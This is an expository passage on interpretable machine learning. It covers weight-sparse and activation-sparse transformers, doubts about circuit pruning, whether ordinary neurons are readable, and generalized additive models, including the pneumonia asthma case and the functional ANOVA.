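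One response is to leave the network unchanged and interpret its activations afterwards. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few patterns from a much larger dictionary. Because the method is post hoc, the patterns it finds may not be the ones the model uses. Another response is to change the network so that its own units are easier to interpret, and an early attempt did this by changing the activation function. According to *Anthropic's SoLU Softmax Linear Unit*, a summary of that work, the share of neurons for which a person could quickly form a clear hypothesis rose from 35 to 60 per cent, but the change may have made some of the others even harder to interpret.

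### Training with almost every weight at zero

A more drastic change is to remove most of the connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers at OpenAI on Python code while forcing the great majority of weights to be zero. A neuron in an ordinary network connects to thousands of others, but in these models it connects to only a few dozen, according to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025). With so few connections, a neuron cannot easily spread a concept over many channels. Superposition also creates interference weights, connections that exist only because patterns overlap. A member of the team writes in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that the main advantage of weight sparsity is a straightforward guarantee that there are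 no interference weights.

Each training step begins with an ordinary update to all the weights. The program then keeps the largest entries in each weight matrix, ignoring their signs, and sets the rest to zero:

$$W_{t+1} = \mathrm{Top}_{k_t}\big(W_t + \Delta_t\big)$$

Here $W_t$ is a weight matrix at step $t$, $\Delta_t$ is the ordinary update and $\mathrm{Top}_{k_t}$ keeps the $k_t$ largest entries. A weight that falls to zero can become non-zero again, because the optimiser still computes an update for it. Training starts with every weight allowed to be non-zero, and $k_t$ falls steadily to its target over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is non-zero at the end.

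The limit is the same kind as in best-subset selection, and the finished model meets it exactly. But the procedure keeps whichever weights are largest at the time instead of searching for the best set, and Gao and colleagues think it explores the possible sets inefficiently.

Two further choices help keep the models readable. At most a quarter of the activations at each point in the network may be non-zero, because some activation sparsity helps, though too much makes the models worse. The models also have a dense table that adjusts the prediction based on the latest token alone. The table is large but easy to explain, and it means the sparse weights don't have to store which tokens commonly follow which.

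Making a model of fixed size sparser worsens its predictions but makes its computations easier to isolate. Widening the model while keeping the number of non-zero weights constant improves both its predictions and the ease of isolating its computations. The model's description gets slightly longer because it must specify where each non-zero weight sits in a larger matrix, but the extra length grows only with the logarithm of the matrix's size.

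### Finding the circuit for a task

Even a very sparse model has far too many weights to read in full. Gao and colleagues therefore wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations of some Python code. In one, it must decide whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. In another, it must decide whether `.add` or `+=` should follow a variable, which depends on whether an earlier line made the variable a set or a string. Others test whether it distinguishes a `for` loop from a `while` loop, or a list from a dictionary.

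For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 per cent for the correct continuation. A circuit consists of nodes and edges. A node is a single neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one residual channel, and an edge is a non-zero weight between two nodes. A pruning program learns an on-off switch for every node, balancing errors on the task against the number of nodes left on. A switched-off node is frozen at its average activation, so it carries no information about the current input. The same switches apply to every prompt and token.

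The researchers compared a sparse model and a dense one with the same pretraining loss, so both predicted ordinary code equally well. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller. The circuits were sufficient for their tasks, because freezing everything outside a circuit left performance intact. They were also necessary, since removing only a circuit's few nodes severely damaged performance.

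### Two circuits in detail

A small circuit is not automatically an understandable one, so Gao and colleagues spent about a day working through each of three circuits by hand, having chosen them because they looked simple. The string-closing circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Its main step takes place in an attention head, the part of an attention layer that decides which earlier tokens to copy from. The current token supplies a query, and each earlier token supplies a key and a value. The better a key matches the query, the more of that token's value the head copies. The circuit works as follows:

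1. Two neurons in the first MLP layer read the token that opens the string. One is positive for either kind of quotation mark, so it detects quotation marks. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
2. In layer 10, an attention head uses the detector as its key. The last token always supplies the same positive query, so the head attends to the opening quotation mark and ignores the text in between.
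3. The head copies the recorded type to the last token, where a positive value favours a closing double mark and a negative value a closing single mark.

The two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Because of the other 32, these parts may also contribute to other computations. Only some of the nodes kept exactly the same meaning across all the training data.

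The bracket-counting circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. A value channel in an early attention head is active at every opening bracket. The head attends equally to all the tokens so far, so it outputs the channel's average over them, which the model uses as an estimate of how deeply the list is nested. A later attention head predicts a double closing bracket if this estimate exceeds a threshold.

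An average is a poor way to count. Suppose the channel has a value of 1 at an opening bracket and 0 everywhere else, and the threshold is 0.15. After ten tokens, a nested list with two opening brackets averages 0.2 and a flat list with one averages 0.1, so the model classifies both correctly. After forty tokens, the nested list averages 0.05 and falls below the threshold. Stray opening brackets earlier in the file would push a flat list above the threshold.

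Gao and colleagues used the circuit to predict two errors and then produced them. A code comment containing unmatched brackets made the model close a flat list with two brackets, and a very long nested list made it predict only one. The long-list error occurred in the pruned circuit, the complete model and dense models of similar ability. These results are better evidence for the description of the circuit than the circuit's small size, because the description correctly predicted behaviour that nobody had used to find it.

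The other two circuits would have been much harder to find without a task to prune for. The bracket circuit's channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and units that the simplified account leaves out have another 1,217. The circuit that tracks a variable's type uses seven channels with 100 edges. The researchers were optimistic only about the string-closing circuit being traceable from the weights alone. In the more complex tasks, concepts were still partly spread over groups of nodes that also had other functions, although much less than in dense models.

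### Can pruning invent a circuit?

A pruned circuit's low task loss does not prove that the whole model solves the task the same way. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026) reports a replication with models trained on short stories. Its author found smaller circuits in the sparse models on two of three tasks, with a weaker result on the third, and then tried to make the method fail.

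One of the tasks was to choose "he" or "she" to match a name. In a nonsense version of this task, the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The model had no reason to have learned this rule, yet pruning found a circuit that followed it with more than 95 per cent accuracy, using about 30 nodes compared with about 10 for the genuine task. With thousands of nodes to choose from, pruning can find a set that happens to produce the desired answer when switched off.

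Another test used sentences with two names, which the model had to complete with a pronoun matching the first name. The author pruned using only sentences whose names differed in gender, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun opposite to the second name's gender. The complete model was right 81 per cent of the time when both names had the same gender, so it could not have been relying on that shortcut. Many of the pruned circuits did rely on it and got nearly every same-gender sentence wrong.

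Part of the problem is normalisation, which rescales the network's activations to a standard size. Switching off most nodes shrinks the activations, so normalisation amplifies the few that remain, and a weak signal can then determine the answer. When the author fixed the scale at its value in the complete model, the circuits became much larger.

As the author says, these experiments are stronger evidence against the pruning method than against sparse training. They also set switched-off nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues froze them at their averages, which the author thinks may give more faithful circuits. But the sixteen-fold difference depends on how small a circuit pruning can find, and it is not known whether the difference would hold under a stricter method. Experiments on individual nodes and the successful predictions further support the string-closing and bracket-counting circuits.

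*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) used stricter controls to study pruning, a way to get sparsity with less compute by deleting the smallest or least used weights from a trained dense network. The models were vision transformers that sort photographs into classes, and pruning removed 70 or 90 per cent of their weights. Zhang looked for the smallest set of nodes (the circuit) that reproduced each model's decisions about one class, limited the amplification from normalisation, and compared only circuits that matched their own models equally well. On average, the dense model needed 15.0 per cent of its nodes, and models pruned by the main method needed 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points more. The pruned models' circuits contained 3 to 9 times fewer weights, but only because pruning had removed weights everywhere.

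The two studies differ too much for Zhang's result to contradict that of Gao and colleagues. Zhang's models process images, keep at least a tenth of their weights and became sparse only after learning their task. Zhang's result still shows that counting non-zero weights is not enough to establish that a network makes its decisions in a simpler way.

### Explaining one weight at a time

A circuit describes what some weights do in one task, but the same weights may do something else in another. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether a short description could predict when a single weight matters anywhere in the training data. They set each sampled weight to zero in turn and recorded the passages where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then read those passages and wrote up to 100 candidate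 rules as small computer programs, such as one that picks out verbs of speaking.

The researchers scored each rule by restoring the deleted weight only where the rule applied, and then only where it did not. Suppose deleting the weight raises the model's loss by 0.010. If restoring it where the rule applies leaves the loss 0.001 above normal, the rule recovers 90 per cent of the weight's effect. If restoring it everywhere else leaves the loss 0.008 above normal, those places account for 20 per cent. The score is the lower of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8, and the pass mark was 0.75. A rule also had to apply to no more than half of the text, because a rule that covered everything would recover the whole effect without explaining it.

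| Model | Weights set to zero | Non-zero weights that pass on the original text | Non-zero weights that pass reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Python model | about 99% | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Story model, sparse | about 98% | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Story model, dense | none | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | none | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The last column is the most informative because many rules described only accidental features of the text that the language model used to write them. By that measure, a non-zero weight in the sparse story model was about six times as likely to have a good description as one in the dense model with the same architecture and training data.

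Even so, 85 per cent of the non-zero weights in the best model had no reliable description. Some of them hardly affect the output, so little is lost by leaving them unexplained. But only about a quarter of the weights with a large effect in the sparse models passed. Counting the zeros as explained would bring the Python model to about 99 per cent, but the zeros do not compute anything. A rule that passes also describes only when a weight matters. To follow a prediction, a reader would also need to know what the weight contributes then and how it works with the weights around it.

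### The cost, and a bridge to dense models

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues could reduce this somewhat, because many neurons stop responding to anything during training and better software could skip the multiplications by zero. But they don't expect networks with scattered non-zero weights ever to approach the efficiency of dense ones, so they consider it infeasible to build a leading model this way. They also struggled to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

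They therefore tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside an existing dense model and connected the two at every layer by bridges. Each bridge has an encoder, which converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which converts them back. The training rewarded accurate conversion and matching the dense model's predictions when a computation began in one model and finished in the other.

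In a test on the string-closing task, the researchers gave both models a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They then set the sparse model's channel for quotation mark type to the value it would have after a single quotation mark, and passed that change across the bridge to the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quotation mark rose steeply. A similar intervention on whether a line of code should end with a colon had a weaker effect.

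A bridged sparse model is a post hoc explanation of the dense model, so Rudin's objection that the reader does not know where the two differ applies in full. The two experiments show that one channel in each sparse model corresponds to something the dense model uses, but not that the circuits match as a whole. Training a bridged model also still takes a lot of compute, although Gao and colleagues suggest reducing this by training it only on a narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception.

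### Few active units instead of few connections

Another way to make a network sparse is to limit how many units can be active at once, without constraining the weights. The active units can change with every token. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small model of this kind on children's stories. Each of its five MLP layers has 8,192 neurons. For each token, a layer keeps the 8 largest activations and sets the others to zero, so a neuron is rarely active and has to specialise.

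A language model tested whether the neurons were understandable. It wrote a description of each of 100 neurons from the passages that activated the neuron most, then used only that description to judge which of 20 other passages would activate it. Its judgements were right 86.6 per cent of the time for the sparse model and 60.5 per cent for a dense model with the same loss, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A dense model with as many neurons as the sparse one scored 66.7 per cent, so most of the gain came from the limit on activity rather than the extra width.

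The researchers also looked for small sets of neurons that could reproduce a single prediction. For a story about a hungry boy, the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98, and 11 neurons were enough to reach 95 per cent of that probability. Some of them respond to the last few words, and one responds to a character's hunger. Across 15 other prompts, the median was 12 neurons. The researchers found these circuits by switching off everything else, so the doubts about pruning apply here too. However, changing the hunger neuron did shift the prediction away from eating.

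Extra width can make up for the limit on activity. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models and summarised their losses in a formula:

$$\text{loss} \approx 1.696 \times M^{-0.038} \times K^{-0.015}$$

$M$ is the ratio of neurons in each MLP layer to residual channels, and $K$ is the maximum number of those neurons that can be active. Cutting $K$ from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3 per cent, and making the layers about 2.3 times as wide brings it back down. The dense model with the same loss as the main sparse model had one-eighth as many neurons per layer.

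*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to much larger models, with 203 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Their ParityTransformer places a bottleneck before every MLP layer. The bottleneck rewrites the residual stream as a sum of a few patterns from a very large dictionary, much as a sparse autoencoder would. The MLP layer receives only that sum, so any pattern the bottleneck drops cannot influence it. This makes the patterns part of the computation rather than a later description of it. The attention layers have no such bottleneck.

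At this size, the dictionary would normally take too much memory to store and too much time to search at every layer. Mack and colleagues avoid storing it by computing most patterns from their index numbers as needed. In a model with 2,048 channels, their method guarantees that no two patterns overlap by more than about 4.5 per cent, where 100 per cent means they are identical. The program also searches the dictionary as a tree, scoring only the branches below patterns it has already selected.

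The larger ParityTransformer reached a loss of 2.808 after training on 20 billion tokens, while a dense model reached 2.828 after only 3 billion. Each training step also takes longer, and Mack and colleagues estimate that training takes 8 to 14 times the resources needed for a dense model of similar ability. But the patterns worked at least as well as those of a sparse autoencoder for identifying concepts, and better for steering the model's output.

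| | Weight-sparse transformer | Sparse Transformer | ParityTransformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the limit applies to | Non-zero weights, about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models | Active neurons, 8 of 8,192 in each MLP layer | Patterns that enter each MLP layer |
| Training text | Python code | Children's stories | Educational web pages |
| Cost of matching a dense model's loss | 100 to 1,000 times the computation | 8 times as many MLP neurons | 8 to 14 times the training computation |

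Activation sparsity is easier to impose than weight sparsity, but it constrains the model less. It limits how many units a reader has to consider for one token, but each of those units may still connect to every channel. Weight sparsity limits the connections, so the same small circuit can describe the model's behaviour on every prompt of a given kind.

The Sparse Transformer can also be used to check post hoc methods, because its true units are known. Korznikov and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on one of its layers, with the right number of patterns and the right number active at once. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the true patterns had an average similarity of only 0.465 to the closest ones the autoencoder found. A transcoder, which learns to imitate the whole layer and not just its output, reached 0.709. Both methods were set up with information that nobody has about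 an ordinary model, so these results are good evidence that post hoc decompositions can miss what a network computes.

### Are ordinary neurons readable already?

All these designs assume that an unconstrained network is too tangled to read. In late 2026, several groups argued that its neurons are mostly readable. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) treats the positive and negative activations of each neuron as separate "poles". It estimates that about 90 per cent of the poles in Qwen3-32B, an ordinary language model, have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models.

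Cammarata also rejects superposition as the explanation for the early examples. Almost no neurons in the last layer of Inception v1 were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent were after changes to the architecture that kept the size and training data the same. In smaller versions of the improved network, neurons covered broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car, whereas superposition would predict that they combine unrelated concepts. Many apparently unrelated responses in language models can be traced to how the neuron developed. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later came to respond to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that sequence.

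Cammarata acknowledges that the 90 per cent figure depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be to be ignored. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a similar conclusion at Anthropic by examining what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model is active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the Gospel of John. These inputs are unrelated, but the neuron adds the name "John" in both cases. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

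Short descriptions of neurons can also predict their behaviour. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents describe neurons in a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks. Given only a description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that some neurons are still polysemantic. Shone and Dunlap report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons chosen without any extra training steered a model about as well as trained methods, but were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text.

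These findings weaken the case for limiting activity. Mack and colleagues compared their patterns with those of sparse autoencoders, but Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that the MLP neurons of ordinary models are already as sparse a set of features as those autoencoders provide. If those neurons are also readable, using 8 to 14 times the resources to get a new set needs a stronger justification. In the other studies, the dense models may have scored low partly because they were small and were described with simpler tools. Still, Korznikov and colleagues used the same tool on their sparse and dense models and found a large difference. When they trained a narrower dense layer to imitate a sparse one, each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse neurons, so superposition can occur when a layer has to copy more units than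 it has. Cammarata disputes that ordinary training produces the same mixture.

The case for limiting connections is less affected, because even readable neurons do not make a short explanation if a prediction depends on too many of them. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their loss from rising by more than 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. These neurons may not all matter to a particular choice between two words, but nobody could read through that many for every token.

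The connections between neurons may also be harder to interpret than the neurons themselves. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects concepts to overlap in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not in the neurons, because overlap everywhere would create too much interference. Neurons communicate through the residual stream, so if Linsefors is right, a reader could know what every neuron in a dense model means and still be unable to tell from the weights which connections matter and which are side effects of the overlap. Weight sparsity is meant to remove those side effects, but so far it has done so only in small models.

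## Compositionality in additive models: a prediction as a sum of readable parts

Readable neurons do not make a readable network if they affect one another through thousands of connections. An additive model avoids this problem because its parts never affect one another. Each part computes a number from one input, or sometimes from two, and the model adds the numbers up. Statisticians call the basic form a generalized additive model:

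$$g(\mathbb{E}[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j)$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[y]$ is the expected outcome, $\beta_0$ is a constant, and each $f_j$ is a curve that can take any shape. A linear model is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

The link function $g$ sets the scale on which the parts add up. For a probability $p$ it is usually the log odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$. Suppose a high fever adds 1 to a patient's score on this scale. It then raises a 10 per cent risk of death to 23 per cent, and a 50 per cent risk to 73 per cent. The fever adds the same amount to every patient's score, but its effect on the probability depends on the patient's other inputs.

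If the effect of one input on the score depends on another, no sum of single-input curves can represent it. Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, therefore added a limited number of terms that each take two inputs:

$$g(\mathbb{E}[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

### Fitting the parts

*InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) describes the explainable boosting machine, a widely used way to fit the parts. Training starts with a flat curve for each input. The program grows a small decision tree that uses only the first input to predict the model's current errors, and adds a small fraction of the tree's output to that input's curve. It then does the same for each of the other inputs and repeats the cycle, up to 5,000 times in the settings Nori and colleagues recommend. Because each step is small,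 the order of the inputs does not matter. The trees for one input add up to a curve made of flat steps, which works as a lookup table, so a reader never has to look at the trees.

After fitting the curves, Lou and colleagues hold them fixed and look for pairs of inputs that explain the remaining errors. Fitting a full term for every pair would take too long, so they first rank the pairs with a quick test. For each pair, the test cuts the range of each input at one point, which divides the cases into four groups, and predicts the average remaining error in each group. It tries every combination of cuts and ranks the pair by how much the best combination reduces the error. Only the top pairs get a full term.

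A neural additive model uses neural networks instead of trees. Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (*Neural Additive Models*, 2020) gave each input its own small network and trained all the networks together. The units inside each network are hard to interpret, but readers can understand the network without interpreting them. A network with one input and one output computes a curve, and a plot of that curve shows everything the network does. Agarwal and colleagues therefore call the plots an "exact description" of how the model computes a prediction.

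### Reading the parts

A graph for each input plots its contribution to the score against its value. A heatmap shows each pair term, using colour for the contribution of each combination of values. The program shifts every part so that it averages zero over the training data, so a value above zero means that the input raises the prediction relative to the baseline.

Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, fitted a model of this kind to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, 10.86 per cent of whom died. The records held 46 features, including age, blood pressure, laboratory results and findings from chest X-rays. The finished model had 56 parts, one for each feature and 10 for pairs of features.

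The age curve stays near −0.27 until 50, crosses zero at about 70 and reaches 0.35 at 86. The heatmap for age and cancer shows that risk rises with age among patients without cancer but falls among those with it, perhaps because childhood cancers differ from adult ones. The heart-rate curve exposed an oddity in the records, in which 91 per cent of patients had a rate of 0 and nobody had a rate between 40 and 120, apparently because the people who compiled the data had entered normal rates as 0.

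Small bumps in a curve can be accidents of the sample. Caruana and colleagues refitted the model to 100 resampled versions of the data and drew error bars from the variation. They doubted an apparent fall in risk after age 100 because the bars were wide above 90. Such bars are only a rough guide because, as *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (2026) points out, the large-sample behaviour of most boosting algorithms is unknown.

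### The asthma error

The pneumonia records came from a mid-1990s project to predict which patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions. But a rule-learning system trained on one of the project's datasets produced the rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

The rule matched the data because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher. If hospitals had used a model with this rule to decide admissions, they would have sent home patients who needed care.

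The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it, for example by removing the asthma column and retraining, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else was wrong. If pregnant women had also received prompt treatment, for instance, a network could have learned that pregnancy protects against pneumonia. The project instead chose logistic regression, an additive model with one weight per feature, in which a person could change the asthma weight by hand.

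Twenty years later, the model that Caruana and colleagues fitted to the data also gave asthma a negative score. They could see this on the asthma graph and could repair it by deleting the graph or redrawing it so that asthma raises the score. Neither repair changes any other part of the model, and because the graph averages zero, deleting it does not shift the average score. The graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also looked suspicious, since both conditions lowered the predicted risk. Those patients may also have received earlier or more aggressive care. Researchers on the original project had not noticed either problem.

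The asthma graph described the records correctly, and using the pattern would have improved the model's score on other patients from the same records. Recognizing the problem therefore required someone who knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The additive structure let that person check one graph against this fact without understanding the other 55 parts. It could not provide the right value, though. The records contain little information about how asthmatic patients fare without intensive care, so anyone who redraws the graph must get the value from elsewhere.

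### Different parts, same predictions

The asthma repair relies on the model having a well-defined "effect of asthma", which additivity alone does not guarantee. Adding 5 to one curve and subtracting 5 from another leaves every prediction unchanged. Centring the curves at zero removes this ambiguity, but pair terms introduce a greater one, because any curve of a single input can be moved into a pair term that includes that input without changing the predictions.

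Take two independent fair bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a model that outputs their product. The model could put the whole product in the pair term and leave both curves flat. A reader would conclude that neither input matters alone. It could also split the product like this:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Mean | Main effect of $x_1$ | Main effect of $x_2$ | Interaction | Total |
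|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 | +1/4 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/4 | −1/4 | +1/4 | −1/4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/4 | +1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/4 | +1/4 | +1/4 | +1/4 | 1 |

Now each input has its own effect, as large as the interaction. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) point out in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* that even the apparent type of interaction is arbitrary. The product is 1 only when both bits are 1, so it looks like a logical "and". But it also equals $x_1 + x_2$ minus a term that is 1 when at least one bit is 1, and that term looks like an "or". All these versions describe the model without error, so we cannot use descriptive fidelity to choose between them.

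The functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) decomposition settles the matter with a rule: an effect belongs to the smallest set of inputs that can express it. Let $w(a,b)$ be the share of cases with $x_1 = a$ and $x_2 = b$. The pair term must then satisfy

$$\sum_b w(a,b)\, f_{12}(a,b) = 0 \;\text{ for every } a, \qquad \sum_a w(a,b)\, f_{12}(a,b) = 0 \;\text{ for every } b$$

and each main effect must average zero. In a table with a row for each value of $x_1$ and a column for each value of $x_2$, the pair term must average zero along every row and every column. Any row with a non-zero average contains something that $x_1$ could express alone.

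Lengerich and colleagues turn this into a procedure that leaves the predictions unchanged. For the product of two bits, it works as follows:

1. The pair table starts with rows (0, 0) and (0, 1), which average 0 and 1/2. Moving these averages into the curve for $x_1$ leaves rows of (0, 0) and (−1/2, 1/2).
2. The columns now average −1/4 and 1/4. Moving these into the curve for $x_2$ leaves rows of (1/4, −1/4) and (−1/4, 1/4).
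3. The curve for $x_1$ has values of 0 and 1/2. Moving its average of 1/4 into the constant leaves −1/4 and 1/4.

The result is the split in the table above. With unequal weights, the program may need to repeat the row and column steps several times.

Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) explain in *Generalized Functional ANOVA* that the parts are also uncorrelated with one another when the inputs are independent. The variance of the output therefore divides exactly among them. The product of two fair bits has a variance of 3/16, and the two main effects and the interaction each account for 1/16. If the whole product were put in the interaction term, that term would account for all of the variance.

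The decomposition depends on the population as well as the model. If $x_2$ were 1 in 90 per cent of cases, the product would nearly always equal $x_1$, and the main effect of $x_1$ would grow from ±0.25 to ±0.45 even though the model had not changed. Lengerich and colleagues found that the strength of the main effects in a model of COMPAS scores varied considerably with the distribution they assumed. A reader who compares two additive models therefore needs to know which population each decomposition is based on.

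Skipping this step can produce absurd readings. In a model of Californian house prices, the original heatmap for latitude and longitude put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. The problem disappeared after Lengerich and colleagues moved the main effects out of the pair term. Fitting the curves before the pairs, as Lou and colleagues do, reduces the problem but does not remove it. In a model of deaths in intensive care fitted that way, the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, still changed noticeably after the main effects were moved out of the pair terms.

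### Correlated inputs that trade effects

The functional ANOVA gives one description of a given function. It does not help when the data fail to determine which function is right. Suppose that $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$. A model can then add any curve $h$ to the first part and subtract it from the second:

$$f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) = \big[f_1(x_1) + h(x_1)\big] + \big[f_2(x_2) - h(x_2)\big]$$

The two versions would give different predictions only if $x_1$ and $x_2$ differed, which never happens in the data. Centring does not help, because $h$ can average zero too. Statisticians call this problem concurvity. It is similar to the way correlated blood tests can be swapped for one another in a sparse linear model, but it involves curves and is harder to spot.

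In *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023) give an example in which the inputs have no linear correlation. They draw $x_1$ from a bell curve centred on zero, set $x_2$ to its absolute value, and train a neural additive model to predict $x_2$. The model can use $x_2$ directly, learn a V-shaped curve for $x_1$, or mix the two. Theirs mixed them, and the two contributions had a correlation of 0.92.

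They then trained neural additive models on California house prices from 60 random starting points. The importance of correlated inputs, such as latitude and longitude, varied widely between runs. The contributions of a district's population and number of households largely cancelled out, so each variable's graph showed a strong effect even though their combined effect was small.

Siems and colleagues reduced the problem by penalising the average correlation between the parts. The curves became more consistent and the cancelling effects shrank, but the prediction error rose by about 10 per cent. When two inputs were strongly correlated, the penalty pushed the model to use one and neglect the other, and the choice could differ from run to run. The models were therefore easier to read but no more reliable for judging which input matters. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in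 interpretability of additive models*, add that the penalty removes only linear correlation. In their simulation, the parts still depended on each other non-linearly, and it remained hard to tell what either input contributed. They suggest showing experts several models that predict about equally well.

An explainable boosting machine learns in tiny steps, visiting each input in turn, so two identical columns should end up with roughly equal shares of the effect. This is more stable than choosing one column arbitrarily, but it makes each column look half as important as it would alone. Sharing effects among correlated inputs also complicates the asthma repair. If wheezing, another feature in the records, had absorbed part of the apparent benefit of asthma, deleting the asthma graph would leave that part in place.

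Correlation also makes interactions harder to identify. If $x_2$ is nearly equal to $x_1$, then $x_1 x_2$ is nearly $x_1^2$, which a curve in $x_1$ alone can represent. Ferrere and colleagues show that the functional ANOVA remains unique for correlated inputs if every combination of values within their ranges has at least some minimum density. *When Are Neural Interaction Discoveries Real?* (2026) warns that, in practice, strong correlation makes interactions hard to distinguish from simpler effects long before uniqueness fails.

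### Too many pairs, and effects that pairs miss

The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of inputs. The 46 pneumonia features form 1,035 pairs, and 1,000 features would form 499,500. Nobody could read that many heatmaps, so the program has to select a few, and selecting them takes a lot of data. In simulations with 100 inputs, Lou and colleagues needed at least a million cases before their quick test ranked the true interactions reasonably well.

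Correlated inputs can also lead the quick test to select false pairs. When Lou and colleagues made an irrelevant input almost a copy of a relevant one, the test selected a pair containing the irrelevant input. They argue that this does little harm, because the false pair lost most of its weight as training continued.

Some effects need more than two inputs. Suppose the output is 1 when an odd number of three fair bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. Knowing any two bits does not help predict the output, so every curve and every pair term is flat, and the best additive model with pairs predicts 1/2 for every case, however much data it has. Adding a term for all three bits would solve the problem, but a heatmap can show only two inputs, and 46 features form 15,180 triples. *SCAN* (2026) describes a neural additive model designed to select and estimate such higher-order terms. It also converts the fitted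 terms to a unique form, but a function of three or four inputs is still hard to picture.

How often this matters depends on the data. Ferrere and colleagues decomposed models trained on several tabular datasets and found that single inputs and pairs of inputs often accounted for most of the variation in the output. This is encouraging for tabular data, although the remaining variation may matter a great deal in particular cases.

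### What separate reading gives, and what it leaves out

Within these limits, the graph of each part of an additive model shows everything that part computes, so what a reader learns from it stays true whatever the other parts contain. Post hoc feature scores for a neural network lack this guarantee, because an input's influence may depend on all the other inputs.

Murdoch and colleagues nevertheless consider modular models, their term for compositional ones, harder to understand than sparse or simulatable models. Their definition doesn't limit the number of parts or the work needed to combine them. A doctor working out one pneumonia prediction would have to look up 56 values, add them and convert the total to a probability. The doctor can check the asthma graph in seconds but cannot easily say which patients the model would send home.

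The difficulty grows with the number of terms. Caruana and colleagues also built a model with 4,456 terms to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. For each of three patients, they displayed only the six terms that raised the risk most. One patient had a predicted risk of 93 per cent, and the list included 40 earlier hospital stays, 19 of them in the past year. The score has to rise by about 5 to get from the overall readmission rate of 8.9 per cent to that prediction. The six terms add only 1.5, so most of the increase comes from terms that the reader does not see. Each displayed graph is exact, but the six together explain only part of the prediction, much like a post hoc explanation.

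As with sparse models, separate graphs help only if the reader knows what the inputs mean. An additive model of photographs would have an exact curve for the brightness of each pixel, but the reader could not tell from these curves what the model had recognised.

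## Compositionality in neural networks: concepts, modules and experts

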